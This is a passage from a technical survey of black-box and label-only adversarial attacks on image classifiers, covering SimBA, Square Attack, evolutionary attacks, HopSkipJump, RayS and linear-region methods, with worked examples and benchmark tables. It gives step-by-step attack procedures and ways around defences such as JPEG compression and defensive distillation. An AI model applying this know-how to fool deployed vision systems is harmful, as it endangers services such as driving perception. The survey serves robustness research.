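| (1, 0) | 3 | 0.953 | Starting point |
| (1, 0.8) | 2.2 | 0.900 | Keep |
| (1.8, 0.8) | 4.6 | 0.990 | Reject |
| (0.2, 0.8) | −0.2 | 0.450 | Keep; the model errs |

On any linear two-class model, SimBA would reach the same point as FGSM with ε = a if it went through every input value, as it did here. On images, it usually stops long before it has gone through them all.

Because the directions are at right angles, T accepted steps of size a produce a change with l2 length exactly a√T. Guo and colleagues used a = 0.2, so the length reaches 5 after 625 accepted steps. Halving the step size allows four times as many steps for the same length. Each update took 1.4 to 1.5 queries on average, about as expected if the first sign tried is right half the time.

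Guo and colleagues tested two sets of directions. Each direction in the first set changes one colour value of one pixel. Each direction in the second adds a smooth, low-frequency wave from the discrete cosine transform, which JPEG compression also uses. The table shows their 2019 results on an ImageNet ResNet-50.

| Attack | Goal | Mean queries | Mean l2 change | Success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NES | Any wrong class | 28,174 | 8.27 | 85.4% |
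| Bandits | Any wrong class | 5,251 | 5.00 | 80.5% |
| SimBA, pixels | Any wrong class | 1,665 | 3.98 | 98.6% |
| SimBA, waves | Any wrong class | 1,283 | 3.06 | 97.8% |
| NES | Chosen class | 20,614 | 11.39 | 98.7% |
| SimBA, pixels | Chosen class | 7,899 | 9.53 | 100% |
| SimBA, waves | Chosen class | 8,824 | 7.04 | 96.5% |

A few difficult images raise the means. The median untargeted attack took 944 queries with pixels and 582 with waves. Waves work faster on most images, but for some the low frequencies may contain no adversarial example, just as ZOO's reduced search space contained none for the bagel.

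### Square Attack: random squares at the edge of the budget

SimBA's steps are small and permanent. Square Attack makes large changes that later steps can reverse. For an l∞ budget it works like this:

1. Cover the image with vertical stripes one pixel wide. In each stripe, shift each colour channel by +ε or −ε at random.
2. Choose a square at a random position, with a side length set by a schedule.
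3. For each colour channel, draw +2ε or −2ε and add it to the whole square. Clip the result to the budget and the valid pixel range.
4. Query the model. Keep the change if the margin is lower than the best so far, and discard it otherwise.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 until the margin is negative or the queries run out.

After clipping, every value is ε above or below its original, unless the valid range prevents it. In the ImageNet tests, the first squares each cover 5% of the image, and the schedule halves this share eight times over 10,000 queries. On a 224×224 image, the side of the square shrinks from 50 pixels to 3.

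The three-class model shows why being able to reverse a step matters. Treat its two inputs as pixels, use squares of one pixel, and set ε = 0.8:

| Query | Margin | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| (1.8, −0.8) | 2.3 | Random start |
| (1.8, 0.8) | 4.6 | Reject |
| (0.2, −0.8) | 0.7 | Keep |
| (0.2, 0.8) | −0.2 | Keep; the model errs |

Raising x₂ fails at first but succeeds once x₁ is low. SimBA can get stuck on this model. If its first direction is (0, −1), lowering x₂ cuts the correct class's probability from 0.913 to 0.803, so SimBA keeps the change. It then lowers x₁ and reaches (0.2, −0.8), where the model still classifies the input correctly and SimBA has no directions left to try.

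The l2 version of Square Attack can't set each value independently, because the budget limits the total length of the change. It picks two windows at random, erases the change in one, and uses the freed budget to enlarge the change in the other. The pattern it adds there has two peaks of opposite sign.

For targeted attacks, Andriushchenko and colleagues replaced the margin with cross-entropy on the target class. They suspect the margin did worse because the highest-scoring class other than the target keeps switching among ImageNet's 1,000 classes, so successive changes to the image tend to cancel out.

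### Why simple search works on images

On a linear model, the best l∞ change is at a corner of the budget, where every input value moves up or down by the full allowed amount, as in FGSM. *DeepSearch* (Zhang, Chowdhury and Christakis, 2019) compares the lowest and highest allowed setting of each value, moves to the better corner, and repeats from there because real networks are not linear. Square Attack also searches these corners, but it doesn't need to find the best one, since Al-Dujaili and O'Reilly's tests showed that an attack can succeed when only some of the signs are correct.

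Changing neighbouring pixels together also helps the attack, because convolutional networks slide small filters over the image and a filter responds most when the attacker can change all of its inputs. If the attacker changes 36 pixels, a 6×6 square completely contains a 3×3 filter in 16 positions, a 4×9 rectangle in 14, and a 2×18 strip in none. Andriushchenko and colleagues prove that shapes as close as possible to a square contain the most filter positions.

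Using the same sign across the square also helps when the gradient is similar throughout it. If the margin's slope is the same at every pixel of a 50×50 square, a shared sign adds up all 2,500 contributions, while independent random signs mostly cancel and leave the equivalent of about 40 pixels' contributions.

Tests on an ImageNet ResNet-50 at ε = 0.05 support this explanation. All the versions below fooled the model on every image.

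| Shape of the change | Signs | Mean queries |
|---|---|---|
| Scattered pixels | Independent | 401 |
| Scattered pixels | One per colour channel | 339 |
| Square | Independent | 153 |
| Rectangle | One per colour channel | 93 |
| Square | One per colour channel | 73 |

Starting from independent random signs instead of stripes raised the mean number of queries from 73 to 91 and the median from 11 to 26. On VGG-16, another ImageNet classifier, the median was one query, so the stripes alone were enough for at least half of the images.

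Finally, many directions lower the score. If the score were exactly linear, either adding or subtracting any direction with a nonzero slope would lower it. Guo and colleagues found that one of the two lowered the score for 73% of single-pixel directions and 98% of low-frequency waves. The waves also tended to lower it faster. An attacker can therefore lower the score with directions chosen in advance, without finding the steepest one.

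### How the budget and the goal affect the cost

On the same ResNet-50 at ε = 0.05, Square Attack averaged 73 queries, SignHunter 129, and Bandits 727. But this advantage depends on the task being easy. The table shows Square Attack's 2019 results on Inception v3, which was harder to fool.

| Goal | Budget | Failures | Mean queries | Median queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any wrong class | l∞, 0.05 | 0.3% | 197 | 24 |
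| Any wrong class | l∞, 4/255 | 5.4% | 1,013 | 391 |
| Any wrong class | l2, 5 | 7.1% | 1,100 | 385 |
| Chosen class | l∞, 0.05 | 0.0% | 4,584 | 2,859 |
| Chosen class | l2, 5 | 33.5% | 19,794 | 15,946 |

The query counts cover only successful attacks. Targeted attacks could use up to 100,000 queries under l∞ and 60,000 under l2, compared with 10,000 in the main untargeted tests. Under l∞, untargeted attacks needed five times as many queries when the perturbation limit was about a third as large, and attacks aimed at a wrong class chosen in advance needed 23 times as many.

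SimBA with waves failed on 35.5% of images in the untargeted l2 test, five times as often as Square Attack. Andriushchenko and colleagues attribute this to SimBA never undoing a step, which means it can't replace a poor early step with a better one once the change reaches the allowed length. In the targeted l2 test, SimBA failed less often than Square Attack, on 25.5% of images compared with 33.5%.

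### Evolutionary attacks and local search

Evolutionary attacks keep several candidate images instead of one. *GenAttack* (Alzantot, Zhang and colleagues, 2018) used a population of six for targeted attacks. It scores each candidate by the logarithm of the target class's probability minus the logarithm of the other classes' total. It keeps the best candidate unchanged for the next round and creates the rest by mixing input values from two parents, adding random noise and clipping the result to the budget. Better candidates are more likely to become parents. However, the mixing rule as printed takes more values from the weaker parent, because the scores are negative until the attack succeeds.

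With ε = 0.05, GenAttack succeeded on 96.5% of CIFAR-10 images with a median of 804 queries, and on all 100 ImageNet images with a median of 11,081. It lowered the ImageNet median from 97,493 by searching for a smaller noise pattern, enlarging that pattern to fit the image, and reducing the mutations whenever progress stalled. Alzantot and colleagues give 14,737 for NES, which estimates gradients, but Ilyas and colleagues reported 11,550 in their own tests, so GenAttack's advantage over gradient estimation may be small.

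GenAttack's advantage over ZOO is clearer on models with non-differentiable preprocessing. When the defence reduced the number of brightness levels in ImageNet images, GenAttack succeeded on 95% of them and ZOO on 8%. When the defence applied JPEG compression, the rates were 89% and 0%, although this test allowed a larger ε of 0.15. GenAttack's mutations are large enough to survive rounding that can erase ZOO's tiny steps.

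*An Evolutionary, Gradient-Free, Query-Efficient, Black-Box Algorithm for Generating Adversarial Instances* (Lapid, Haramaty and Sipper, 2022) introduces QuEry Attack, which applies Square Attack's changes to a population of candidate images. The attack starts each of 70 candidates with stripes, mutates them with random squares, and swaps stretches of pixels between parents. It minimises the margin plus the l2 norm of the change, which favours candidates closer to the original image.

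On an ImageNet ResNet-50 at ε = 6/255, QuEry Attack succeeded on every image with a median of 211 queries, while Square Attack succeeded on 99.0% with a median of 248. QuEry Attack's apparently larger lead on CIFAR-10 is suspect, because Square Attack's success rate on Inception v3 fell from 95.5% to 89.5% as ε grew from 6/255 to 24/255. Every adversarial example allowed at the smaller ε is also allowed at the larger one, so Square Attack was probably poorly tuned for this test.

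Local search tests many small changes before keeping any. In *Simple Black-Box Adversarial Attacks on Deep Neural Networks*, Narodytska and Kasiviswanathan start with a random 10% of pixel locations and change each one separately to see how far the correct class's probability falls. They then alter the five most effective pixels together and look for the next candidates in small squares around them. They limit how many pixels change, but only loosely limit how much each one changes.

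Their attack raised the error of one CIFAR-10 network from 11.65% to 97.63% while altering 3.75% of the pixels on average. They describe the ranking of pixels as an implicit approximation of the gradient, although the attack never computes a gradient to follow. They also say that the number of altered pixels bounds the average number of queries, but the attack uses a query for every pixel it tests, including those it doesn't alter. On a 224×224 image, the first round alone would take about 5,000 queries.

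### Work from 2025 and 2026

Recent papers mostly use these attacks as baselines or building blocks. *Revisiting Adversarial Perception Attacks and Defense Methods on Autonomous Driving Systems* (2025) uses SimBA on driving-perception models and calls it a strong baseline. *DP-TRAE* (2025) keeps SimBA's accept-or-reject rule but changes blocks of neighbouring pixels together, which saves queries. *Reinforcement Learning Inspired Black-box Adversarial Attacks for Computer Vision* (2026) proposes an alternative to random search, also meant to use as few queries per image as possible.

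*Discovering Natural Transformation Vulnerabilities in Black-Box Vision Models* (2026) searches over edits described in ordinary language rather than over pixel changes. It uses the margin to guide the search, with a limit of 100 queries. These edits have no l∞ or l2 budget, so its query counts are not comparable with those above.

The filter-based explanation may not fully apply to vision transformers, which divide an image into patches instead of sliding small filters over it. Large squares should still work against them, since a 50-pixel square always covers at least four complete patches of 16×16 pixels. In 2026, Javeri and colleagues tested a defence against score-based attacks on one vision transformer, ViT-B/16, and two ResNets. The 2025 comparison in the previous section used a ResNet-50, an architecture from 2015.

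### Where trial and error stalls

The acceptance rule works only if the proposed change produces a measurable change in the score. Suppose the two-class model rounds its probabilities to two decimals and SimBA uses a step of 0.1. Raising x₂ leaves the score at 0.95 and lowering it gives 0.96, so SimBA permanently discards a useful direction. Larger steps help, as they do when estimating gradients, unless the score is flat across the whole budget, in which case the search rejects every proposal. A service can also alter its scores so that the attacker makes the wrong decisions, as Javeri and colleagues' defence does.

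When a model's scores vary randomly, each comparison takes more queries. Alzantot and colleagues attacked a CIFAR-10 defence that drops half the pixels at random and reconstructs the image. To compare candidates reliably, they averaged the scores from 32 queries for each one. The attack succeeded on 70% of images at ε = 0.15, with a median of about 188,000 queries.

Random search also has no guarantee of finding an adversarial example. Andriushchenko and colleagues prove that a variant of their method reaches points where the gradient is as small as desired if the objective is smooth and there is no perturbation budget, but such points may still have a positive margin. The proof covers squares with independent signs, not the shared signs that work best in practice. If the gradient alternates in sign like a checkerboard, a 2×2 square with one shared sign has no first-order effect on the margin.

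A failed search may therefore reflect the choice of attack. *An Empirical Study of Derivative-Free-Optimization Algorithms for Targeted Black-Box Attacks* (Ughi, Abrol and Tanner, 2020) compared several targeted attacks on the same networks. One was Parsimonious, which starts with every value at −ε and switches blocks of pixels to +ε when that lowers the objective. Square Attack usually did best on ordinary networks. On a CIFAR-10 ResNet-50 at ε = 0.05, it succeeded on 97% of images within 1,000 queries, compared with 94% for Parsimonious.

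The order changed on an ImageNet ResNet-50 with adversarial training, which includes adversarial examples in the training data. With ε = 0.1 and 15,000 queries, Square Attack succeeded on 7% of images and Parsimonious on 33%. A tester who ran only Square Attack would therefore have missed adversarial examples for at least 26% of the images. Images on which both attacks failed may still have adversarial examples.

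## Attacking with predicted labels alone

Score-based attacks keep a change to the input when it moves the model's score in the attacker's favor. If a model returns only its top label, nearly every small change leaves that label the same, so the attacker learns almost nothing from trying one. The label changes only at the decision boundary, so label-only attacks, often called decision-based or hard-label attacks, have to search there. Most start from an input that the model already misclassifies, however different it looks from the original, and then shrink the difference while keeping the label wrong.

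### Finding the boundary

In the two-class model with margin 3x₁ − x₂, suppose the original input is (1, 0) and the attack starts at (0, 1), where the margin is −1. The attacker queries the midpoint of the segment between them, keeps the half whose ends have different labels, and repeats. Ten queries locate the boundary to within about a thousandth of the segment's length. The segment crosses the boundary at (0.25, 0.75), an l2 distance of 1.06 from the original. The nearest boundary point, (0.1, 0.3), is 0.95 away, so the attacker still has to move along the boundary to get closer.

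On images, the first boundary point is usually much too far from the original image. In *Low-Cost Hard-Label Adversarial Attack with Theoretical Foundations*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) measured an average l2 distance of 49.4 when they started from Gaussian noise on an ImageNet ResNet-50. The attacks below can reach distances under 1 on such a network.

### The Boundary Attack

Brendel, Rauber and Bethge (2017), in *Decision-Based Adversarial Attacks*, introduced the first effective label-only attack on ImageNet networks that needs no substitute model. It starts from random pixels that the model misclassifies or, for a targeted attack, from an image of the target class. It then takes a random walk:

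1. Draw Gaussian noise and scale it to a small fraction of the current distance from the original.
2. Add the noise and adjust the result so that it is as far from the original as before. Query this sideways move.
3. If the label is still wrong, move slightly towards the original and query again.
4. Keep the new point if the label is still wrong. Otherwise, go back to the old point.

The attack adapts the lengths of its sideways and inward steps. Near a flat boundary, about half of the sideways steps should keep the label wrong, so the attack shortens them if far fewer do. It also shortens the inward steps when they fail too often, and it has converged when their length approaches zero.

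On ResNet-50, the Boundary Attack's median squared change per input value was 1.0 × 10⁻⁷, compared with 0.75 × 10⁻⁷ for DeepFool and 2.2 × 10⁻⁷ for the Carlini–Wagner attack. But it used 1.2 million forward passes per image, while DeepFool used 7 forward and 37 backward passes and Carlini–Wagner used 16,000 of each.

### HopSkipJump

The Boundary Attack discards every failed move, although each failure shows which side of the boundary a point is on. Chen, Jordan and Wainwright (2019), in *HopSkipJumpAttack*, use those labels to estimate which way the boundary faces. Let φ(z) be +1 if the model misclassifies z and −1 if it doesn't. For l2 distance, iteration t works like this:

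1. **Search.** Use binary search between the current misclassified point and the original x to find a point x_t just on the wrong side of the boundary.
2. **Estimate.** Draw B random directions u_b of length 1, query each point x_t + δu_b, and compute g = 1/(B − 1) · Σ [φ(x_t + δu_b) − φ̄] u_b, where φ̄ is the average of the B values of φ.
3. **Step.** Move from x_t in the direction of g by a distance of ‖x_t − x‖/√t. If the model classifies the new point correctly, halve the step until it doesn't.
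4. **Repeat.** Start the next iteration from the new point.

The estimate resembles the random-direction estimates that attackers make from scores, but it uses only the sign of each change. The estimate points roughly perpendicular to the boundary, into the wrong region. The step can take the input further from the original, but the line back to the original then usually crosses the boundary at a closer point. Subtracting φ̄ reduces random error when x_t is slightly off the boundary and one label is more common than the other.

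In the two-class model, suppose the attacker at (0.25, 0.75) tries eight evenly spaced directions instead of random ones. The labels depend only on whether each direction raises or lowers the margin:

| Directions | Values of φ | Sum of φ·u |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) and its opposite | −1, +1 | (−2, 0) |
| (0, 1) and its opposite | +1, −1 | (0, 2) |
| (1, 1)/√2 and its opposite | −1, +1 | (−1.41, −1.41) |
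| (1, −1)/√2 and its opposite | −1, +1 | (−1.41, 1.41) |

The total, (−4.83, 2), is only 4° from the true perpendicular, (−3, 1). The first step has length 1.06 and leads to (−0.73, 1.16) if we ignore limits on the input values. The next binary search finds the boundary at (0.18, 0.55), which reduces the distance from 1.06 to 0.98. Another round with the same directions reduces it to 0.97.

On images, Chen and colleagues use 100√t directions and set δ to the distance from the original divided by d, the number of input values. Their stopping rule for l2 requires about 26 queries per binary search on a 224×224 colour image. The l∞ version moves by the signs of g and returns towards the original by clipping each value. The weight that controls the return has opposite meanings in the formula and the pseudocode, so copying both literally would break the search.

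The table shows median l2 distances on ResNets for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet.

| Images and goal | Attack | 1,000 queries | 5,000 queries | 20,000 queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, any wrong class | Boundary Attack | 2.78 | 2.34 | 0.27 |
| CIFAR-10, any wrong class | HopSkipJump | 0.56 | 0.21 | 0.13 |
| CIFAR-10, chosen class | Boundary Attack | 7.83 | 5.91 | 0.59 |
| CIFAR-10, chosen class | HopSkipJump | 2.53 | 0.41 | 0.21 |
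| ImageNet, any wrong class | Boundary Attack | 36.86 | 31.95 | 2.71 |
| ImageNet, any wrong class | HopSkipJump | 9.75 | 2.30 | 0.84 |
| ImageNet, chosen class | Boundary Attack | 87.49 | 82.91 | 40.92 |
| ImageNet, chosen class | HopSkipJump | 71.99 | 38.79 | 10.95 |

On ImageNet, a distance of 0.84 corresponds to about half a step per pixel value on a 256-step brightness scale. Targeted attacks on ImageNet are much harder, and HopSkipJump's had not converged after 25,000 queries.

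### Searching over directions

Another family of attacks searches for the direction from the original input in which the boundary is closest. Let r(v) be the distance at which the label first changes along direction v. Each label is only a yes or no, but the attacker can use binary search to measure r(v) as a number, then minimise it. The OPT attack estimates the slope of r, and each estimate takes several binary searches. Its successor, Sign-OPT, changes the direction slightly and queries once at the old distance, and if the model misclassifies that point, the boundary is closer in the new direction.

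RayS doesn't estimate slopes at all. Chen and Gu (2020), in *RayS*, designed it for l∞ budgets and consider only directions that move every value up or down by the same amount:

1. Start with every sign positive.
2. Flip blocks of signs in the same order as SignHunter, from the whole list down to single values.
3. After each flip, query once at the best distance so far. If the model is right there, undo the flip.
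4. If the model is wrong, keep the flip and use binary search to find the new, shorter distance.

On the two-class model, again ignoring limits on the input values, the search goes as follows:

| Signs | Result | Best distance |
|---|---|---|
| (+, +) | The model never errs | None |
| (−, −) | The model errs beyond 1.5 | 1.5 |
| (+, −) | Right at 1.5; undo | 1.5 |
| (−, +) | Wrong at 1.5; search again | 0.75 |

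The final distance, 0.75, is the smallest possible l∞ change. RayS compares distances, whereas SignHunter compares scores. The printed pseudocode for RayS has the two branches of the binary search the wrong way round.

*ADBA* (2024) reduces the number of binary searches by querying two candidate directions at the same distance. If only one of them fools the model, that direction is better, and the attacker doesn't need to find exactly where either one meets the boundary.

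With a limit of 10,000 queries and ε = 0.05, RayS fooled an ImageNet ResNet-50 on 99.8% of images, using a mean of 574 queries and a median of 296. Chen and Gu report a success rate of only 19.9% for HopSkipJump. That is hard to reconcile with the tests in the HopSkipJump paper, where the median l∞ distance on a ResNet-50 was 0.017 after 5,000 queries, well below the 0.05 limit, so RayS's lead on ImageNet is probably smaller than reported. On CIFAR-10 both attacks succeeded more than 99% of the time, and RayS used about a fifth fewer queries on average.

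To explain why flipping signs works, Liu and colleagues show that RayS can approach the gradient signs used by FGSM if it chooses good blocks to flip. They don't show that its choices will be good enough on a real network. Another of their theorems implies that drawing directions at random would take about 1.5 × 10¹³ draws to reach even weak alignment on CIFAR-10 (the paper prints this as 1.5¹³, which would be only about 200).

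### What replaces the loss, and what it costs

Rescaling the logits doesn't change the predicted label, so it can't affect a label-only attack. The attacker doesn't need the training loss, and uses distance from the original input as the attack objective instead of a function of the model's scores.

Attacks that use only predicted labels avoid the rounding problems that stop cross-entropy attacks. Brendel and colleagues tested the Boundary Attack on networks protected by defensive distillation, where FGSM failed completely. On MNIST, the median squared change to the image was 0.0042, compared with 0.0036 on an ordinary network. On CIFAR-10, the changes were about 1.5 times as long as on an ordinary network but still very small.

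Chen and Gu argue that distance is also a better guide than a loss, because the closer of two boundary points is always better. On Feature Scattering, a defence with strong label smoothing, RayS left 44.5% robust accuracy after up to 40,000 queries, while PGD left 70.4% with cross-entropy and 54.8% with a margin loss. FAB, which also measures distance but follows exact gradients, left 40.8% on the same defence in Naseer and colleagues' tests. The advantage seems to come from using distance, and doesn't require giving up gradients. On a network with standard adversarial training, PGD was more effective than RayS, leaving 50.6% robust accuracy compared with 54.0%.

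Attacking with labels alone takes more queries. At ε = 0.05 on an ImageNet ResNet-50, RayS averaged 574 queries using only labels, about eight times the 73 that Square Attack averaged using scores. The tests used different images, so the ratio is approximate.

Surprisingly little of this cost comes from seeing only the sign of each change. Xu, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Improving the Convergence Rate of Ray Search Optimization for Query-Efficient Hard-Label Attacks*, show that when an attacker learns only the signs of the slopes along q random directions at right angles, the squared cosine between the estimated and true gradients averages

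[1 + 2(q − 1)/π] / d.

With exact slopes it would be q/d, so each sign is worth about 64% of an exact slope. An attacker can estimate a slope from scores anywhere, but can get its sign from labels only at the boundary, and so must keep running binary searches to return there. Some queries can also be riskier than others if the service flags certain inputs.

### Attacks for small query budgets

HopSkipJump uses more than 100 queries before its first step, which is too many under some query limits. *Hard-label based Small Query Black-box Adversarial Attack* (Park, Miller and McLaughlin, 2024) introduces SQBA, which gets its first directions from the gradients of a second model that the attacker owns. When these gradients stop helping, SQBA switches to HopSkipJump's gradient estimate, with about a tenth as many random directions.

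SQBA gets only labels from its target, but it isn't free of gradients or losses, because it computes both on a second model. With 100 queries on a CIFAR-10 ResNet-18, SQBA succeeded on 38.4% of images, Sign-OPT on 8.5% and HopSkipJump on 1.2%, all under the same limit on the size of the change. With 1,000 queries, SQBA still led HopSkipJump, but by less (82.0% against 60.5%). Using a different second model lowered SQBA's success at 100 queries to 28.1%.

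Xu and colleagues' attack, ARS-OPT, speeds up Sign-OPT with momentum. It combines the current direction with its accumulated past movement and estimates the slope at the resulting look-ahead point. ARS-OPT-S also draws its random directions from a smaller 56×56 pattern, and PARS-OPT adds gradients from other models. The table shows mean l2 distances for untargeted attacks on two ImageNet networks. Swin is a vision transformer, and QEBA is a version of HopSkipJump that searches a smaller space.

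| Attack | Other models used | Inception-v4, 2,000 queries | Inception-v4, 10,000 | Swin, 2,000 | Swin, 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HopSkipJump | 0 | 44.53 | 11.65 | 45.86 | 10.64 |
| Sign-OPT | 0 | 48.23 | 8.79 | 53.40 | 9.90 |
| QEBA | 0 | 16.54 | 3.66 | 31.11 | 7.02 |
| ARS-OPT | 0 | 46.60 | 9.30 | 41.91 | 7.21 |
| ARS-OPT-S | 0 | 25.02 | 3.92 | 23.04 | 3.99 |
| SQBA | 1 | 19.03 | 7.42 | 20.40 | 7.56 |
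| PARS-OPT | 2 | 9.91 | 3.05 | 12.73 | 3.23 |

Momentum alone helped on Swin but not on Inception-v4, where Sign-OPT was slightly better at 10,000 queries. Searching a smaller space made a much bigger difference on both. An attacker with no second model would do best with QEBA on Inception-v4 and with ARS-OPT-S on Swin. Xu and colleagues also attacked CLIP, a model trained on captioned images. Within 10,000 queries, Sign-OPT succeeded on 19.4% of images, ARS-OPT on 30.7% and PARS-OPT on 78.8%.

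### Choosing where to start

Two attacks from 2026 use fewer queries by choosing a better starting point. Liu and colleagues' DPAttack is designed for l∞ budgets and builds its first direction from the original image. It splits the image into small blocks, measures how much each frequency varies between blocks, adds random noise with the same variation, and takes the signs of the result as the direction. Generating this direction takes no queries, but choosing the block size does.

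On a ResNet-50, the average distance to the decision boundary was 0.078 in this direction, compared with 0.518 in RayS's starting direction and 0.354 in ADBA's. DPAttack then flips runs of equal signs together, which leaves about 6,000 to 20,000 units to search on an ImageNet image instead of about 150,000. Liu and colleagues report higher success rates than earlier label-only attacks, especially with few queries.

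Their explanation is that networks are most sensitive to the frequencies that vary most in the image. But for brightness, which they identify as the most sensitive channel, the correlation on ResNet-50 was only 0.03. Simple coloured squares also gave a starting distance of 0.091. The advantage may therefore come mostly from changing neighbouring pixels together, as in Square Attack.

Finding a starting point is harder for targeted attacks, because random noise is almost never classified as the chosen class. The attacker can take an image of that class and use the signs of its differences from the original image as a direction. But the signs discard the sizes of the differences, so the direction may never reach the class. *GuidedRay* (Yuan, Shen and colleagues, 2026) reports that such directions reached the chosen class 38.7% of the time on CIFAR-10 and 10.1% on ImageNet.

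GuidedRay therefore makes many variants of the image by rotating it, cropping it, changing its colours or adding noise. It tests each resulting direction with one query and passes RayS the first one that works. On CIFAR-10 at ε = 0.03, GuidedRay reached the chosen class for 31.3% of images within 1,000 queries, compared with 14.1% for RayS and 8.7% for HopSkipJump. Within 5,000 queries, it succeeded on 81.0%.

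On ImageNet, the attack succeeded on only 40.2% of images within 5,000 queries, even with a generous perturbation budget of ε = 0.2. Giving it 30 images of the chosen class instead of one raised this to 77.4%, so a large part of the difficulty is finding a starting point. On an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network, it succeeded on 5.7% of images within 5,000 queries, while no other attack tested there exceeded 1.3%.

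### Noisy labels and curved boundaries

Binary search can't recover from a wrong answer. Suppose the two-class model returns class 2 at (0.5, 0.5) by chance, although the margin there is 1. The search then continues between that point and (1, 0), gets class 1 every time, and ends at (0.5, 0.5), which isn't adversarial. Nearby queries also return class 1, so every φ equals the average and HopSkipJump's estimate is zero. Repeating each query and taking the most common label helps but multiplies the number of queries.

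HopSkipJump became unstable when Chen and colleagues used it against an MNIST defence that classifies random points around the input and takes a vote. They fixed this by making the attack's binary search less precise. It then succeeded on 82% of images within 2,000 queries at an l∞ distance of 0.3.

Curvature limits how far from the boundary point the attacker can probe. Chen and colleagues prove that the expected estimate points in nearly the right direction if δ is small compared with 1/d. But at a distance of 10 on a 224×224 image, their rule for δ changes each value by only about 0.0000002. Rounding to 256 brightness levels would erase a change that small, but curvature affects larger probes more.

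A curved boundary can also have several local minima, points that are closer to the original image than the rest of the boundary around them. Ten runs of the Boundary Attack on one image ended at two different points, both at similar distances from the original. Chen and colleagues suspect that targeted HopSkipJump can get trapped at a bad local minimum because it starts from an arbitrary image of the target class.

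RayS has a related weakness. It rejects a direction after one query if the model is right at the best distance so far, because Chen and Gu say the boundary in that direction can then only be further away. This is true only if the label stays wrong once it has changed. If the direction enters and leaves a thin region of wrong labels before that distance, RayS misses a closer adversarial example.

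## Using known weights without a loss

An attacker who can read a ReLU network's weights doesn't need queries to locate the decision boundary. The boundary consists of flat pieces, and the weights give the exact equation of each one. Finding the nearest point on a single piece is a routine optimisation problem that doesn't require the training loss. But a deep network has far too many pieces to check them all.

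### How a ReLU network becomes linear

Call a ReLU unit on when its input is positive and off otherwise. Take a network with two input values, two hidden units and two classes:

h₁ = 3x₁ − x₂ + 1

h₂ = x₂ − 0.25

f₁ = max(h₁, 0) − 1

f₂ = 3 · max(h₂, 0)

At (1, 0), h₁ is 4 and h₂ is −0.25, so the first unit is on and the second is off. While this pattern holds, the logits are 3x₁ − x₂ and 0, as in the two-class model used so far. If x₂ rises above 0.25, the second unit switches on, f₂ becomes 3x₂ − 0.75, and the margin for class 1 becomes 3x₁ − 4x₂ + 0.75.

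For a general network with one hidden layer, let D be the diagonal matrix of ReLU slopes from the Jacobian formula, with 1 for on and 0 for off. Then

f(z) = W₂D(W₁z + b₁) + b₂ = Vz + a,

where V = W₂DW₁ and a = W₂Db₁ + b₂. Deeper networks have one such D per hidden layer, and the same substitution works layer by layer.

The formula holds for every input z that produces the same on/off pattern. Each hidden unit adds one linear inequality, which keeps the unit's input from changing sign, so the linear region is a polytope, a shape with flat faces. In the small network, h₁ is never negative when both inputs are between 0 and 1. The region around (1, 0) is therefore the part of the valid range where x₂ ≤ 0.25, and the rest of the range is the only other region.

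### The smallest change within one region

Within a region, the attacker looks for the smallest δ that lets a rival class k catch up with the correct class y:

minimise ‖δ‖ subject to (V_k − V_y)(x + δ) + a_k − a_y ≥ 0,

with x + δ inside both the region and the valid range. V_k is the row of V for class k. All the constraints are linear. Under the l2 norm this is a quadratic program, and under l1 or l∞ it can be rewritten as a linear program, in which the objective is linear too. Standard solvers find the true optimum of both kinds. The attacker solves one program per rival class and keeps the smallest change.

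For the small network and the input (1, 0), the solutions are:

| Norm | Region with x₂ ≤ 0.25 | Region with x₂ ≥ 0.25 |
|---|---|---|
| l2 | 0.950, at (0.083, 0.25) | 0.75, at (0.55, 0.6) |
| l∞ | 0.917, at (0.083, 0.25) | 0.536, at (0.464, 0.536) |
| l1 | 1, at (0, 0) | 0.938, at (1, 0.938) |

The region in the second column gives the smaller value in every norm, even though it doesn't contain the original input. Since there are only two regions, these values are the true minima.

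DeepFool would do worse here. It uses the same linear formula but doesn't check where the formula stops being valid, so under l2 it steps from (1, 0) to (0.1, 0.3). At that point the second unit is on and the margin is −0.15, so DeepFool stops with a change of length 0.95, about a quarter longer than necessary.

### Random search over linear regions

In a large network, following the boundary from one region to the next doesn't work well. Croce and Hein explain that the best point in a region usually lies where several faces meet, so it touches a huge number of neighbouring regions, and any of them might contain something better. Their 2018 attack picks regions at random instead:

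1. Run DeepFool, then use binary search on the line back to the original input x to find a point on the decision boundary.
2. Solve the quadratic program on the region that contains x, and keep the better of the two results.
3. Explore. Keep ten adversarial examples that are at most 1.5 times as far from x as the best one. Draw random points around each, find the region each point belongs to, and solve the program there.
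4. Search locally by doing the same for ten random points around the best example alone.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 twice more, drawing the points from smaller balls each time.

With the published settings, the attack checks at most 1,531 regions per image. Random points are more likely to fall in large regions, so the search favours those and covers more of the input space with each program it solves. When the attack finds a better solution, the printed pseudocode stores the solution from step 2 instead of the new one, which must be a mistake.

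In the small network, the binary search in step 1 ends at about (0.135, 0.288), which is 0.91 from the original. That point is already in the better region, so a random point drawn close to it leads directly to the optimum at 0.75.

Croce and Hein first tested their linear-region attack on two small MNIST networks they had trained, with 50 and 65 hidden units. For 50 test images, they used an exact solver to compute the smallest change that would fool each network. The attack found that minimum for every image on both networks. DeepFool's changes were on average 12% and 14% longer than the minimum, and the Carlini–Wagner attack's were 3% and 7% longer, with a worst case of 45%. The linear-region attack took about two seconds or less per image, and the exact solver took more than 1,000, although Croce and Hein say their version of the solver may have been inefficient.

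Croce and Hein then attacked 18 larger networks, with up to ten hidden layers of 1,024 units, on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and a set of German traffic signs. Their changes to the images were smaller on average than Carlini–Wagner's on 16 of the 18 networks, by 1.3% to 9.0%. Both exceptions were ten-layer MNIST networks. On one of them, Carlini–Wagner found no adversarial example for 12% of the images. The average leaves those images out, so Croce and Hein count only the other network as a case where Carlini–Wagner did better.

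On some images, the linear-region attack did much worse than its average. On one, Carlini–Wagner's change was about a quarter as long. To see whether the search had got stuck, Croce and Hein ran their attack six more times on 79 images where Carlini–Wagner had won by more than 5%, starting each run from the previous result. The changes kept shrinking, and the attack ended up ahead on 24 of the 79, so it had mostly just stopped too early.

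### The 2019 version

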